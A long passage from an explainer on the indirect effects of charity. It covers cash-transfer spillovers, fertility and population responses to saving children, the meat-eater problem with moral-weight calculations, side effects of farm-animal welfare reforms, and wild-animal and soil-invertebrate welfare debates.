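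With this change and the evidence on child deaths, GiveWell now thinks the grants do three to four times as much good per dollar as it previously estimated. In its model for Rwanda, where the figure is 3.3, neighbours account for about a third of the total benefit. If they gained nothing, the figure would be 2.2. The grants would do net harm only if neighbours lost more than recipients gained. The average effect therefore looks positive, although the grants may hurt some people in remote places. GiveDirectly now usually pays every household in a village, which leaves fewer people facing higher prices without extra money.

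The new estimate did not change which charities GiveWell recommends. In GiveWell's *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers* (2024), the programmes it already funds are still at least twice as cost-effective as cash. But GiveWell has not decided whether to also count benefits to neighbours for health programmes that raise people's incomes. Until it does, the comparison counts this effect for cash but not for nets.

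### Does saving a child add a person to the population?

Saving lives also has flow-through effects, later consequences that run through population, income or institutions. The most obvious is that there are more people, but parents whose children survive may go on to have fewer. So

people added = lives saved × (1 − births averted per life saved)

Saving 100 children adds 50 people to the population if it leads to 50 fewer births, and none if it leads to 100 fewer.

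Preventing child deaths can reduce births in several ways. Parents who want a certain number of children may have another if one dies, and parents who expect to lose a child may have extra children in advance. Breastfeeding delays the next pregnancy, so a mother whose baby dies can conceive again sooner. But a malaria programme can also raise births, because a woman without malaria is more likely to carry a pregnancy to term.

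GiveWell commissioned a review of the evidence from David Roodman, *The impact of life-saving interventions on fertility* (2014). He concluded that how much births fall when a child's life is saved depends mainly on how far couples already limit family size. Where women have about two children, saving a child's life should avert nearly one birth. In countries such as Niger and Mali, where few couples limited their families, he thought a third to a half of a birth was more plausible.

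Simple comparisons between countries suggest a far larger response. In 1990, countries with one fewer child death per woman had about four fewer births per woman. But a woman who has more children also has more who might die, so high birth rates partly cause the deaths. Roodman doubted that a family would have four more children because it had lost one.

Studies of the same families over time are more informative, though still imperfect. In the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, the death of a newborn led to about 0.4 to 0.5 extra births on average. In a poor district of northern Ghana, losing a child seemed to make no difference to whether the mother had another. Such comparisons can easily mislead. In a Bangladeshi study, women who had recently lost an older child were several times more likely to become pregnant soon, but so were women who would lose a child later. A future death can't cause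 an earlier pregnancy, so something else, such as poverty, must have been raising both births and deaths.

Roodman also set an upper limit on how much better child survival could have contributed to the worldwide fall in births. Between the early 1950s and the late 2000s, births per woman in developing countries fell by 3.4 and child deaths per woman by 1.6. If preventing a child's death prevents at most one birth, better survival explains less than half of the fall. Education, contraception and rising incomes probably contributed more.

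In a later study of bed nets, *The Effect of Antimalarial Campaigns on Child Mortality and Fertility in Sub-Saharan Africa*, Wilde, Apouey and colleagues (2020) compared regions of 35 countries that received nets at different times and in different numbers. The campaigns reduced the chance of dying before age five by 11.5%. They also raised birth rates by enough to add 0.71 children per woman if the increase had lasted. Women reported wanting fewer children and using more contraception, but they were healthier and more sexually active.

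An increase of 0.71 children per woman implies that women would otherwise have had about 5.1. If one in ten of those children died before age five, an 11.5% reduction in deaths would save about 0.06 children per woman, so the extra births would add about twelve times as many people as the lives saved. But the increase lasted only one to three years and then turned into a decrease. This suggests that many women had children sooner without having more in total, though that can't be confirmed until they have finished having children.

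Walker and colleagues found a similar pattern after the Kenyan cash grants: births temporarily rose by 10%, but the number of children women eventually had did not change. Parents may still have responded to better survival by having fewer children, but this effect would be hard to detect. The grants prevented about 20 deaths per 1,000 births, so even one fewer birth for every life saved would have reduced births by only 2%.

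Saving children in countries with high birth rates probably increases the population for a while, by less than one person per life saved. The increase should be much smaller where most couples already plan their families.

### Do longer lives make countries richer?

Better health makes people more productive, but a larger population can leave each person with less land and equipment. If a health programme raises total output by 5% and the population by 10%, income per head falls by about 4.5%.

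The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argued in 2007 that rising life expectancy in the twentieth century did not raise income per head. From the 1940s, antibiotics, vaccines and DDT sharply reduced deaths from infectious disease. Countries where those diseases had killed the most people stood to gain most, whatever their own economic policies. Acemoglu and Johnson therefore used earlier death rates from these diseases to predict how much life expectancy would rise in each country, then compared the predictions with later growth. They found that a 1% rise in life expectancy increased the population by roughly 1.7 to 2%. Total output grew by less, so income per head may have fallen.

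David Bloom, David Canning and Günther Fink replied that the countries with the most to gain had also been the least healthy in 1940. Poor initial health could slow growth for decades, for example by reducing schooling, and Acemoglu and Johnson had not accounted for this. When Bloom and his co-authors did, better health appeared to raise incomes. In 2014 Acemoglu and Johnson responded with health data from 1900 and a different method, and again found no benefit to income per head. The dispute is hard to settle because health nearly always improved most in the countries where it had been worst, so the data can't easily separate the effect of starting out unhealthy from the effect of getting healthier.

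Birth rates may explain part of the disagreement. Matteo Cervellati and Uwe Sunde found in 2011 that longer lives raised income per head in countries where birth rates had already begun to fall. In other countries, longer lives mainly increased the population. This fits Roodman's conclusion that families respond more to child survival once they are limiting births.

Quamrul Ashraf, Ashley Lester and David Weil built a model from evidence on how health affects schooling, work and population. In their model, raising life expectancy from 40 to 60 years lowers income per head for about the first three decades but eventually raises it by about 15%. A temporary rise in births would add to the early loss, because working adults would have more children to support.

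Studies of individuals are more encouraging. Hoyt Bleakley found that people born after malaria campaigns in the United States, Brazil, Colombia and Mexico earned more as adults than those who grew up with the disease. In 2024 Bloom, Canning and several others found that the effect of health on whole economies was close to what one would predict from such studies. But they measured how productive workers are with a given amount of equipment, so their result doesn't include the fall in output per worker when more people share that equipment.

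Better health makes individuals more productive, but it may do little to raise income per head at first if the population grows quickly. This weakens the claim that health programmes pay for themselves through growth. Any fall in average income has to be weighed against the value of the extra years people live, so it does not by itself make the programmes harmful.

### Is a larger population better or worse?

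When GiveWell published Roodman's review, it pointed out that faster population growth does not necessarily lower living standards. GiveWell's models of malaria nets include higher earnings later in life for protected children but leave out population size.

If one more child survives in a village of 1,000 people with equal incomes but never adds anything to the village's output, everyone else's income falls by about 0.1%. On GiveWell's scale, doubling one person's spending for a year counts as 1 unit, and each further doubling counts the same. A 0.1% loss for 1,000 people is about 1.4 units a year, or 87 over 60 years. GiveWell values saving the life of a child under five at 116 units, so crowding would not cancel the benefit even on this very pessimistic assumption. If the person adds two thirds as much output as an average villager, the loss falls to about 29 units. The size of the village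 makes almost no difference, since in a larger one more people each lose less. But the calculation leaves out any descendants, and someone who values a child's life much less than GiveWell does could reach the opposite conclusion.

More people also emit more greenhouse gases. Daniel Bressler estimated in 2021 that every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 would cause one extra death by 2100 through higher temperatures. In most of the countries where charities distribute nets, a typical person emits less than one tonne a year. On Bressler's estimate, someone who emitted one tonne a year for 60 years would cause roughly 0.014 deaths, and someone who emitted ten times as much would cause 0.14. The estimate leaves out deaths from floods, storms and failed harvests, but there would have to be many times more of these than of the deaths it includes to outweigh the life saved.

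Researchers used to expect global population to affect the climate more. In 2010, Brian O'Neill and colleagues estimated that slower population growth could provide 16 to 29% of the emissions cuts needed by 2050 to avoid dangerous warming. A 2025 study by Mark Budolfson, Michael Geruso and colleagues compared a future in which the world's population peaks and then shrinks with one in which it keeps growing for two more centuries. By 2200 the two populations differ by billions, but temperatures differ by less than 0.1°C. Changes in birth rates take decades to alter population size much, and by then each person should be emitting far less.

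Children saved today will be alive during the decades when emissions are still high, so that result doesn't apply to them directly. But if malaria control added a million people a year for 30 years, and each emitted a tonne a year, their emissions would reach only 30 million tonnes a year, less than 0.1% of what the world now emits from fossil fuels.

A larger population also has advantages. A vaccine or a better crop variety costs the same to invent whether a million people use it or a billion, and a larger population has more potential inventors. The economist Charles Jones has argued that living standards could stop rising if the population shrinks, because fewer people would produce new ideas. This benefit depends on education and opportunity. A child saved in a village without a secondary school is unlikely to become a scientist, though that child's grandchildren might.

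People who agree on all these facts can still disagree about whether a larger population is good. Suppose a charity saves ten children, and their parents then have four fewer children than they otherwise would have. On the total view, which counts every additional happy life as a gain, the four missing births are a loss and the charity has added only six lives. Someone who thinks nobody is worse off for never being born will count all ten children and ignore the missing births. Someone who thinks the world is overcrowded may even welcome the missing births.

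The fertility response therefore reduces the benefit on one view and increases it on another. If each child saved led to one fewer birth, there would be little gain in the number of lives to count on the total view, though parents would still be spared the death of a child. Of these three people, only the one worried about overcrowding has a reason to think that saving the children did net harm, and the harms from crowding and emissions calculated here look too small to justify that conclusion. An argument for net harm would have to depend on something else, such as the meat that the extra people eat or effects many generations from now.

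## Farmed animals: the meat-eater problem and the side effects of welfare reforms

The meat-eater problem is the worry that saving or enriching people increases farmed animal suffering. If it is right, a malaria charity could save every child its donors hoped to save and still do net harm, because those children will grow up to eat chickens that lived in pain. The argument has four premises:

1. Aid adds people to the population or raises their incomes.
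2. More people and higher incomes lead to more animal farming.
3. The added animals have lives so bad that it would be better if they had never existed.
4. The harm to the animals is greater than the benefit to people.

### From a forum post to a philosophy journal

The EA Forum's *Meat-eating problem* traces the argument to *The poor meat eater problem* (Östman, 2009), a post on Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians. Östman had thought charities for the poor were good, even if other causes were better, but now feared that promoting them was "worse than useless". The philosopher Toby Ord replied within days with several of the objections that people still make.

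Bogosian (2015), in *Quantifying the Impact of Economic Growth on Meat Consumption*, tried to put a number on the problem. Richard York and Marcia Gossard had found that Africans eat 1.66 kg more meat a year for every extra $1,000 of national income per person. Bogosian divided this among the kinds of meat that poor African countries produce and eat, then multiplied each amount by an estimate of the suffering behind a kilogram. An extra $1,000 a year for one person would cause, each year:

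- 0.04 to 13 days of suffering for cattle and other large animals
- 0.16 to 41 days for pigs, goats and sheep
- 0.65 to 138 days for chickens and rabbits

The total is roughly 1 to 190 days, with a middle estimate of about 13. The range is wide partly because Bogosian guessed that the results could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

In 2019 Bogosian, writing as kbog, corrected the estimate in *kbog did an oopsie*. The first version had left out fish, although York and Gossard found that Africans also eat 0.79 kg more fish for every extra $1,000. In the new estimate, the yearly harm to animals was 4% of the difference in average welfare between living in India and living in Canada. Bogosian took this as a reason for "general agnosticism" about economic growth, except where it lifts people out of serious poverty. A later note marks this version as out of date too.

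*The meat eater problem* (Weathers, 2016) suggests that the problem might be smaller than some people assumed, but still recommends more support for animal charities and meat alternatives.

*The Meat Eater Problem* (Plant, 2022) is the fullest philosophical treatment. It addresses people who, like Peter Singer, believe that we must rescue a drowning child and that factory farming makes eating meat wrong. Feeding an American for a year involves about five years of chicken life. If the average chicken is as unhappy as the average person is happy, the unhappiness an American meat eater causes is about five times the happiness they enjoy. Plant argues only that people who object to factory farming can't dismiss this conclusion, not that it is true. He thinks it is far less plausible in poorer countries, where most life-saving charities work.

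### Saving one child in Nigeria

Comparing the child with the chickens requires moral weights for animals. The best-known come from Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates*, which expresses the gap between an animal's best and worst possible experiences as a fraction of the same gap for a human. After allowing for the chance that the animals feel nothing, the middle estimate is 0.332 for chickens and 0.089 for carp. These estimates are very uncertain, and the 90% range for chickens is 0.002 to 0.869.

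*GiveWell may have made 1 billion dollars of harmful grants* (Grilo, 2024) collects figures on farmed animals in several countries. In 2022 Nigeria had 1.12 poultry birds per person. This figure counts the birds alive at one time, so it covers both meat and eggs and already reflects how long the birds live. Nigeria also produced about 1.08 farmed fish per person, which adds 0.54 fish-years per person if each fish spends six months on a farm.

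Suppose these animals' lives are half as bad as they could possibly be, the figure Rethink Priorities uses for caged hens in an illustration. Counting a year of healthy human life as 1 unit, the harm caused by each year of a Nigerian's life is

- birds: 1.12 × 0.332 × 0.5 = 0.19
- fish: 0.54 × 0.089 × 0.5 = 0.02

The total harm to animals is 0.21 units for each year a person lives. Grilo values an average year of life in Nigeria at 0.91 units, after allowing for ill health. Saving a child who lives another 60 years would therefore do about 55 units of good for the child and 13 units of harm to animals.

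The table shows the same calculation with the low and high ends of Rethink Priorities' ranges, and with the global average number of farmed birds and fish per person.

| Moral weight (chickens, fish) | Yearly harm, Nigeria | Yearly harm, world average |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0.002, 0) | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Middle (0.332, 0.089) | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| High (0.869, 0.568) | 0.64 | 3.5 |
| *Benefit to the person* | *0.91* | *0.88* |

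At Nigeria's current consumption, saving the child does net good even with the high weights. With the middle weights, it would do net harm if consumption rose above about the world average, which Nigeria could reach within the child's lifetime.

Grilo's own estimates are much worse. In them, the suffering that the average person causes to farmed animals is 2.31 times that person's own happiness in Nigeria and 34.6 times in China. One reason is that Grilo treats a year in the life of a conventional meat chicken as 2.27 times as bad as a year of the happiest chicken life is good. The figure can be that high if brief extreme pain counts for a great deal. For example, *Badness of eating farmed animals in terms of smoking* treats excruciating pain as 1,000 times as bad as disabling pain, and disabling pain as 100 times as bad as hurtful pain. Replacing 0.5 with 2.27 in the Nigerian calculation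 raises the harm to 0.95, slightly more than the benefit.

The other reason is shrimp, which make up half of Grilo's Nigerian total. *Forecasting farmed animal numbers in 2033* estimates that about 230 billion are alive on farms at any time, so they can dominate any estimate that includes them. But Grilo had no national figures for farmed shrimp and assumed that the farmed share was the same everywhere. The moral weight of shrimp is also almost unknown. Varying that weight alone across Rethink Priorities' range moves Grilo's Nigerian ratio from 1.12 to 45.

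### Do the premises hold?

Ord questioned whether aid increases the population, since parents whose children survive may have fewer children. Even if it does, the people charities help are usually poorer than average and may live far from any factory farm. Their extra demand could also raise the price of meat slightly, leading others to buy less. Grilo replies that poorer people also tend to be less satisfied with their lives, so the harm to animals may be no smaller relative to the benefit to the people helped.

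In *Meat consumption and production in developing countries*, Animal Ask (2023) found that countries generally eat more meat and farm more intensively as they get richer, but that some have grown richer without a significant rise in meat consumption per person.

Some of the added animals may have decent lives. Judging by British farms, Ord thought it would probably be better if caged hens had never lived, but he was unsure about chickens and pigs raised for meat and doubted that it was true of beef cattle or sheep. In Nigeria, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization reported that about 80 million of the country's 180 million chickens were in backyard flocks. If those birds' lives are neutral, the harm to birds in the calculation above falls by almost half. But extra demand mostly leads to new farms, and in poor countries these are often intensive.

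The most common reply is that animals matter much less than people. To reverse the result in Plant's American example, a chicken's suffering would have to count for at least 80% less than he supposes. In Nigeria, which has 1.12 birds per person, 11% less would be enough if one counts only birds.

Rethink Priorities based its weights largely on whether research shows that a species has certain traits, such as particular kinds of learning. Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, objects that many of these traits come in degrees. Shrimp and bonobos are both social, for example, but bonobos' social lives are far more complex. Bob Fischer, who led the project, agreed that people should have low confidence in the numbers, but also in the alternatives. Accounting for these differences in degree would lower some weights, while correcting for the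 lack of research on fish would raise theirs.

A GiveWell employee, commenting on Grilo's post in a personal capacity, said he would reject any moral weight that made saving children's lives harmful overall. Another commenter called this motivated reasoning. With weights this uncertain, it seems reasonable to treat a strong conviction that saving children is good as some evidence about them. But anyone who lowers the weight of chickens for this reason should also use the lower weight when judging animal charities.

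Richer societies may also treat animals better, or switch to meat grown from cells. Plant thinks this would come too late in his American example, where a 30-year-old with 40 years left would cause enough suffering in eight years to cancel all his remaining happiness. Nigerians eat less meat now, so there is more time for such changes. With the middle weights, the harm over 60 years would be about 33 units, against 55 units of benefit, even if consumption jumped to the world average after 30 years and conditions never improved.

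### People as causes of harm

Some people object to the argument regardless of the numbers. Bernadette Young, commenting on Bogosian's post, asked why it singled out the poor when rich people eat most of the meat. She said the same reasoning would favour opposing vaccination and universal health care at home. Ord made a similar point about letting one's own family die. The argument would also count against preventing human extinction, from AI or anything else.

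Plant accepts that the problem is worse in rich countries. He denies that it would justify killing people, partly because many moral theories distinguish killing from failing to save, and because murder is a very poor way to help animals. He also considers the view that harm matters less when it results from someone else's choices. Even the philosopher Frances Kamm, who defends a version of this view, seems to discount such effects only slightly.

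But a child has done nothing wrong by being likely to eat chicken in 2050, and may decide not to. Few of us would want a doctor to work out the effects of our diet before treating us. This objection gives a reason to save the child even if the total effect is uncertain or negative, but it doesn't show that the total effect is good.

### The charity that did not get the money

In *How do you deal with the meat eater problem*, a 2024 forum discussion, Ben Millwood argued that the side effect is a distraction. In his view, when someone gives to a global health charity, animals lose far more from an animal charity not getting the money than from any increase in meat eating.

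Grilo estimates that 60 years of life in Nigeria cause 126 units of harm to farmed animals, and that a dollar given to campaigns against cages for hens does 4.59 units of good. If saving a life costs $4,000, giving that money to the campaigns would do about 18,000 units of good, nearly 150 times the harm. Giving $27 to the campaigns would offset the harm. If all animals' moral weights were ten times lower, the harm and the value of the campaigns would both fall tenfold, so the comparison would not change.

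This is a good reason for people who worry about the side effect to give to animal charities, but it doesn't settle whether saving the life is good or bad compared with doing nothing. Plant points out that offsetting helps different animals from the ones the person will eat, and many moral theories don't accept that helping some animals makes up for harming others. Consequentialists face a different problem, because if they think saving the person is harmful and the donation is good, they should donate without saving the person.

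The comparison also assumes that work for animals does what its supporters expect. That work has side effects of its own.

### Less beef, more chickens

Environmental campaigns often encourage people to eat less beef. Producing a kilogram of chicken emits, on global average, about a tenth as much greenhouse gas as producing a kilogram of beef. But according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Trading one moral catastrophe for another* (2021), a cow provides about 500 pounds of beef, which lasts the average American 8.5 years, while a chicken provides only a few pounds of meat. At four pounds a bird, it takes 125 chickens to replace one cow. If each chicken spends seven weeks on a farm, together they live for 17 years, compared with about two for the cow.

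The switch from beef to chicken would avoid roughly 20 tonnes of emissions. If heat kills one person per 4,434 tonnes, as Bressler estimates, and each death means 60 lost years of life, the switch saves about 0.27 years of human life. With the middle moral weight, the harm to the chickens is 17 × 0.332 × 0.5 = 2.8 units, about ten times as much. The switch does net good only if a chicken's weight is below about 0.03, though counting other climate damage would raise that threshold. The calculation also leaves out the cow's welfare. Grilo likewise thinks it is better to replace chicken with beef than the reverse.

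People who give up beef might eat beans instead of chicken, but on the figures above, the total time animals spend on farms rises if chicken replaces more than about an eighth of the beef by weight.

The evidence suggests that people could easily switch from beef to chicken. Between the mid-1970s and the late 2010s, Americans cut their beef consumption by about 40% per person and more than doubled their chicken consumption. Chicken also became cheaper, so this shift does not show how people respond to environmental advice. In a 2022 experiment by Julia Wolfson and colleagues, about 5,000 American adults chose a meal from an online fast-food menu. Labels warning of red meat's effect on the climate raised the share who chose a meal without red meat from about 50% to 61%, but those meals included chicken.

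Messages about animal welfare may work differently. Glynn Tonsor and Nicole Olynk studied American meat purchases and found that news coverage of animal welfare slightly reduced demand for pork and poultry. People seemed to spend the money on food other than meat.

### When a reform changes life on the farm

Moving hens out of cages gives them room to walk, perch and spread their wings, but also makes it easier for them to peck each other to death. Early data often showed more deaths in cage-free barns. Cynthia Schuck-Paim and colleagues examined records from about 6,000 commercial flocks in 16 countries and found that deaths in these barns fell as farmers gained experience, and in recent years no longer clearly differed from deaths in cages. The side effect was real, but farmers could measure it by counting dead hens and learn how to prevent the deaths.

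Slower-growing chickens raise a different problem because they live longer. Modern meat chickens grow so fast that many have trouble walking, so campaigners ask companies to switch to slower-growing breeds. If a bird takes 56 days to reach the weight that a conventional one reaches in 42, producing the same amount of meat takes a third more days of chicken life. The reform then reduces total suffering only if the average day becomes more than 25% less bad. The Welfare Footprint Project, which estimates how long farmed animals spend in pain, thinks the improvement is large enough and that each bird avoids at least 33 hours of disabling pain.

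### Moving production abroad

A strict national law can shift farming to countries with weaker rules, much as a carbon price can shift emissions. Suppose a country bans cages for 100 hens, and foreign farms replace 40 of them with hens in the same kind of cages. The other 60 hens still benefit, so the shift offsets 40% of the gain. The law would backfire only if conditions abroad were so much worse than the old ones at home that the added harm to 40 hens outweighed the gain to 60.

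Britain's pig farms are the usual example. In 1999 Britain banned sow stalls, the narrow crates in which farmers keep pregnant pigs, while other European countries that exported pork to Britain still allowed them. Britain's breeding herd shrank by about 40% over the next decade, and imports grew. The ban caused only part of the decline, because the pound was also strong and outbreaks of swine fever and foot-and-mouth disease hit farmers in 2000 and 2001. In 2001 the European Union agreed to restrict the stalls in all its member states from 2013, which removed much of the difference between British rules and those of its competitors.

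A country or state can also apply its rules to imports. California did this for eggs in 2015, when it began requiring more space for hens. Conner Mullally and Jayson Lusk estimated that by mid-2016 the state had about 35% fewer hens than it would have had without the new rules. But producers elsewhere had to give hens the same space to sell whole eggs in California, so moving production out of state didn't defeat the purpose of the law. Prices were also 22% higher on average over nearly two years, which gave people a reason to buy fewer eggs.

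Farmers' organisations often fight such laws. A commenter on *The marginal $100m would be far better spent on animal welfare* points out that an organisation opposing factory farming is much more likely than a health charity to face a well-funded campaign to undo its work. In this respect, farmed animal welfare is more like AI, as Karnofsky describes it, than like malaria control.

### Momentum or complacency?

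Campaigners also disagree about the long-term effects of reforms. A ban on cages might get people used to the idea that animals' interests matter and make the next reform easier. Or it might reassure them that farming is now humane, so they eat more meat and lose interest in further change. Someone who wants to end animal farming could then see a successful reform as a setback.

Jamie Harris, Ali Ladak and Maya Mathur tested this in an online experiment with about 1,500 Americans, published in 2022. Participants read about current farming practices, about those practices and reforms to them, or about an unrelated topic. Reading about current practices alone slightly increased opposition to animal farming. People who also read about reforms did not differ significantly from either of the other groups. This is evidence against a large effect in either direction, but reading a short text is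 very different from seeing "cage-free" labels in supermarkets for years.

There are examples of both. In 2008 California voters approved more space for hens, pigs and calves, and in 2018 they approved a stricter law that also covered meat from other states. Switzerland banned small cages for hens decades ago, but in 2022 about 63% of its voters rejected a proposal to abolish factory farming. Opponents argued that Swiss animal welfare law was already among the strictest in the world. But the proposal went much further than California's laws, and voters in a country with weaker protections might have rejected it by a wider margin.

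Complacency would make a reform harmful only if the lost progress outweighed the benefit to animals already on farms. Suppose a cage ban improves the lives of 10 million hens a year but delays the end of egg farming in that country. If a caged hen's life is half as bad as possible and a cage-free hen's is a quarter as bad as possible, as in Rethink Priorities' illustration, each year of delay adds as much suffering as a year of the reform prevents. So a ban that comes ten years before egg farming would otherwise have ended does net harm only if it delays that end by more than ten years. The experiment and the votes provide no evidence of a delay that long, but they could not have measured one.

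## Wild animals and insects: land use, farming and conservation

Farmed animals are a small minority of the world's animals. An essay on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics compares 24 billion livestock with at least 60 billion wild land birds, 100 billion land mammals and 10 trillion fish. There are at least a billion billion insects. More than 400 billion billion nematodes, mostly microscopic worms, live in the soil, or about 60 billion for every person.

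Any programme that changes how many people there are, what they eat or how they use land therefore affects huge numbers of wild animals. If those animals matter even slightly, the effects on them may be larger than the ones the programme's designers intended. Roughly,

effect on wild animals = change in their number × average welfare of each

It is uncertain whether an intervention will increase or reduce the number of wild animals, and whether their lives are good or bad. Reducing their number does good if their lives are bad, but does harm if they are good. If there is a 60% chance that a change in land use reduces the number of insects and, independently, a 60% chance that insects' lives are bad, the chance that the change does good is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%.

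### Do most wild animals have bad lives?

In a stable population, each pair of parents leaves an average of two offspring that survive to breed. If a pair produces 1,000 eggs, the other 998 die before breeding, often from hunger, cold or predators. Tomasik (2015) therefore argues in *The importance of wild-animal suffering* that suffering plausibly outweighs happiness in nature. An animal that lives for a day has little time to enjoy anything that might make up for a painful death.

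But an early death is not always painful, since an egg or a new larva may feel nothing. Suppose the two survivors live for 60 days each and the other 998 offspring for one day each. The animals that die young then account for 998 days of life and the survivors for only 120. But if 900 of the young die as eggs, without feeling anything, the remaining 98 account for only 98 days, fewer than the survivors. The comparison also requires weighing a few minutes of dying against weeks of feeding, which nobody knows how to do for an insect. *The unproven and unprovable case*, a reply to Tomasik, finds the arguments for net suffering unconvincing.

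The theoretical case has also weakened. In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng published an evolutionary model which implied that suffering probably exceeds enjoyment in nature. In 2019 Ng and Zach Groff found an error in it. The corrected model does not show which is greater, and a higher rate of early death can raise or lower average welfare, depending on the species.

Some of these animals may not feel anything at any age. Sandler and Palmer (2025), in *The emerging movement against wild animal suffering*, report general agreement that mammals and birds are sentient, and strong evidence that reptiles, amphibians, bony fish and octopuses are too. They describe claims about insects as contested. Elliott and Graham (2026), in *The emerging field of wild animal welfare science*, encourage scientists to study how wild animals feel. Such research may settle some questions about birds and mammals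 long before it reveals much about nematodes.

### Pasture, crops and pesticides

Farming seems to reduce the number of animals in the soil. Grilo (2025), in *Cost-effectiveness accounting for soil nematodes, mites, and springtails*, uses these estimates:

| Type of land | Soil animals per square metre |
|---|---|
| Temperate forest | 8.9 million |
| Tropical forest | 5.3 million |
| Tropical grassland | 3.0 million |
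| Cropland | 1.3 million |
| Pasture | 0.7 million |
| Desert | 0.05 million |

Almost all of these animals are nematodes, but Grilo had no suitable nematode counts for each type of land. Grilo instead assumed that every type has about 51 nematodes for each mite or springtail (tiny, often jumping relatives of insects), so the table's totals are less certain than they look.

Tomasik is less sure about cropland. *Crop cultivation and wild animals*, an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, points out that fertiliser and irrigation can make plants grow faster than they would in the wild, providing more food for insects. Growing crops on about a quarter of the American Great Plains has raised plant growth across the region by about 10%. Crops are also often easier for insects to digest than grass or wood. Some of the harvest ends up as waste that feeds insects elsewhere, so counting only the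 animals in the field can miss part of the effect. Tomasik guesses that the land used to feed one American creates or prevents about 300,000 years of insect life each year, but he does not know which.

Pesticides are just as hard to judge. A spray may kill insects painfully, but insects that die before breeding have no offspring that would die too. However, spraying can kill the predators that limit pest numbers. Over many generations, it may favour insects that lay more eggs, in which case more would die young even if the adult population stayed the same.

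Tomasik is more confident about pasture because cattle eat plants that would otherwise feed insects. In *Vegetarianism and wild animals*, he estimates at least a 60% chance that grazing reduces insect numbers. He therefore ranks beef as the least harmful animal product and thinks it plausibly reduces suffering overall, except where farmers irrigate dry land to grow the grass. He still advises against eating chicken because it clearly harms the birds, while its effect on insects is unclear.

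In *Humanity's net impact on wild-animal suffering*, Tomasik also estimates humanity's total effect. He assumes that people have reduced the number of insects by 10%. Divided among 7 billion people, that means the average person prevents 14 million years of insect life each year. He chose 10% because he distrusts a much-cited finding that invertebrate populations fell by 45% in 40 years. Such figures average the percentage change in each population, which can exaggerate the loss. In an example he quotes, lions fall from 5,000 to 4,500, tigers from 500 to 100 and bears from 50 to five. The average decline is 60%, but the total number of animals falls by only 17%.

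Other estimates are far higher. *Long-Run Human Impact On Wild Animal Suffering*, a blog post, suggests that one person will plausibly prevent 5 quadrillion insects from existing. On Tomasik's figure, a person who lives for 70 years prevents about a billion years of insect life. Even if the average insect lives for a week, that is about 50 billion insects, 100,000 times fewer than the blog post's figure. The blog post may count effects over a longer period, but a gap this large suggests that neither number is reliable.

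### Forest protection and rewilding

If most wild animals have bad lives, protecting a forest may do harm. Tomasik counts the loss of rainforest to cattle ranching as a point in favour of beef. By the same reasoning, the land clearing that made biofuels worse for the climate would be a benefit.

Conservationists have traditionally tried to protect species and ecosystems rather than individual animals. Sandler and Palmer describe critics who argue that conservation may increase suffering by preserving predators and parasites. Most of the critics' current proposals are modest, such as vaccinating wild animals or controlling their fertility, but some critics hope that people will eventually use biotechnology to stop predators from hunting.

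Letting cropland return to temperate forest would increase the number of soil animals about sevenfold, according to Grilo's table. The effect of rewilding depends on which large animals people bring back. Bison eat plants that insects could have eaten, whereas wolves eat deer and so may leave more plants for insects.

Such uncertainty about the sign is a good reason not to destroy habitats as a way of helping the animals in them. People can still clear a forest later if better evidence supports it, but a cleared forest may take centuries to grow back.

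### How soil animals changed Grilo's verdict on charities

In 2024 Grilo argued that saving lives might do net harm because people eat chickens, fish and shrimp. The June 2025 calculation added soil animals and reached the opposite conclusion. It has three steps:

1. The average person in a low-income country uses 8,700 square metres of farmland.
2. Each square metre of tropical grassland that becomes cropland has 1.7 million fewer soil animals.
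3. If those animals' lives are bad, their absence does 8.15 units of good per square metre each year, where 1 unit is a year of healthy human life.

Each year that a saved person lives would therefore do about 71,000 units of good for soil animals (8,700 × 8.15), compared with less than 1 unit for the person. By the same reasoning, Veganuary, a campaign that asks people to go vegan for January, did harm, and buying beef did good, ideally if the buyer threw it away so that other people would not eat less.

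All these verdicts depend on whether nematodes have bad lives, and Grilo put the chance of that at only 58.7%. His central estimate, that a year of a typical nematode's life is about two thirds as bad as a year of perfect health is good, came from Google's Gemini chatbot. If the typical life is instead good to the same degree, and the same holds for mites and springtails, the 71,000 units become a harm.

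The size of the effect is also extremely uncertain, because it depends on how much a nematode matters compared with a person. Grilo's later calculations use the formula

moral weight = (animal's neurons ÷ human neurons)^*k*

An adult of the best-studied nematode species has 302 neurons, and a human has about 86 billion. The table shows how many such nematodes would count as much as one person for different values of *k*. It also shows Grilo's estimates of how large an effect GiveWell's top charities have on soil animals compared with people.

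| *k* | Nematodes equal to one person | Effect on soil animals ÷ effect on people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10.9 billion |
| 0.5 | 17,000 | 610,000 |
| 1 | 285 million | 42 |
| 2 | 81 million billion | 0.00001 |

In August 2025 Grilo preferred a *k* of 0.5 and, as the best way to help animals, recommended a fund that aims to help people. By 2026 Grilo preferred a *k* of 1 but considered anything from 0 to 2 reasonable, so the effects on soil animals could be negligible or almost all that matters. According to *Soil invertebrates*, an EA Forum page Grilo edited in April 2026, Grilo now favours research on these animals over trying to help them by changing land use.

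Over two years, Grilo's view of the same charities went from possibly harmful to enormously beneficial to unknown. These changes came from adding more animals to the calculation and revising guesses about how those animals feel, not from new evidence about malaria nets.

### Saving a bird from a window

Even an intervention designed for wild animals can have an unclear sign. Mal Graham, then strategy director of the charity Wild Animal Initiative, gave the example of bird-safe glass, which has dots or other patterns that birds can see. Collisions with buildings kill between 365 million and 988 million birds a year in the United States, with a middle estimate of 599 million.

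A bird that avoids a window may live for another one or two years, and then most likely a predator kills it. So

net effect on the bird = value of the added life + badness of the window death − badness of the later death

Suppose bird-safe glass gives a bird extra life worth 10 units of welfare and spares it a death at the window that would have involved 5 units of suffering. The glass harms the bird only if its later death involves more than 15 units of suffering, more than three times as much as the collision. Researchers know little about either death, so this is possible even if it seems unlikely. Some birds die quickly of head injuries after hitting a window, while others survive for hours or weeks with broken bones or internal injuries.

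Saving birds may not increase the bird population. If food is scarce, a surviving bird may take food from another, which then starves. One study found that collisions had no detectable effect on bird numbers, but other experts dispute this finding.

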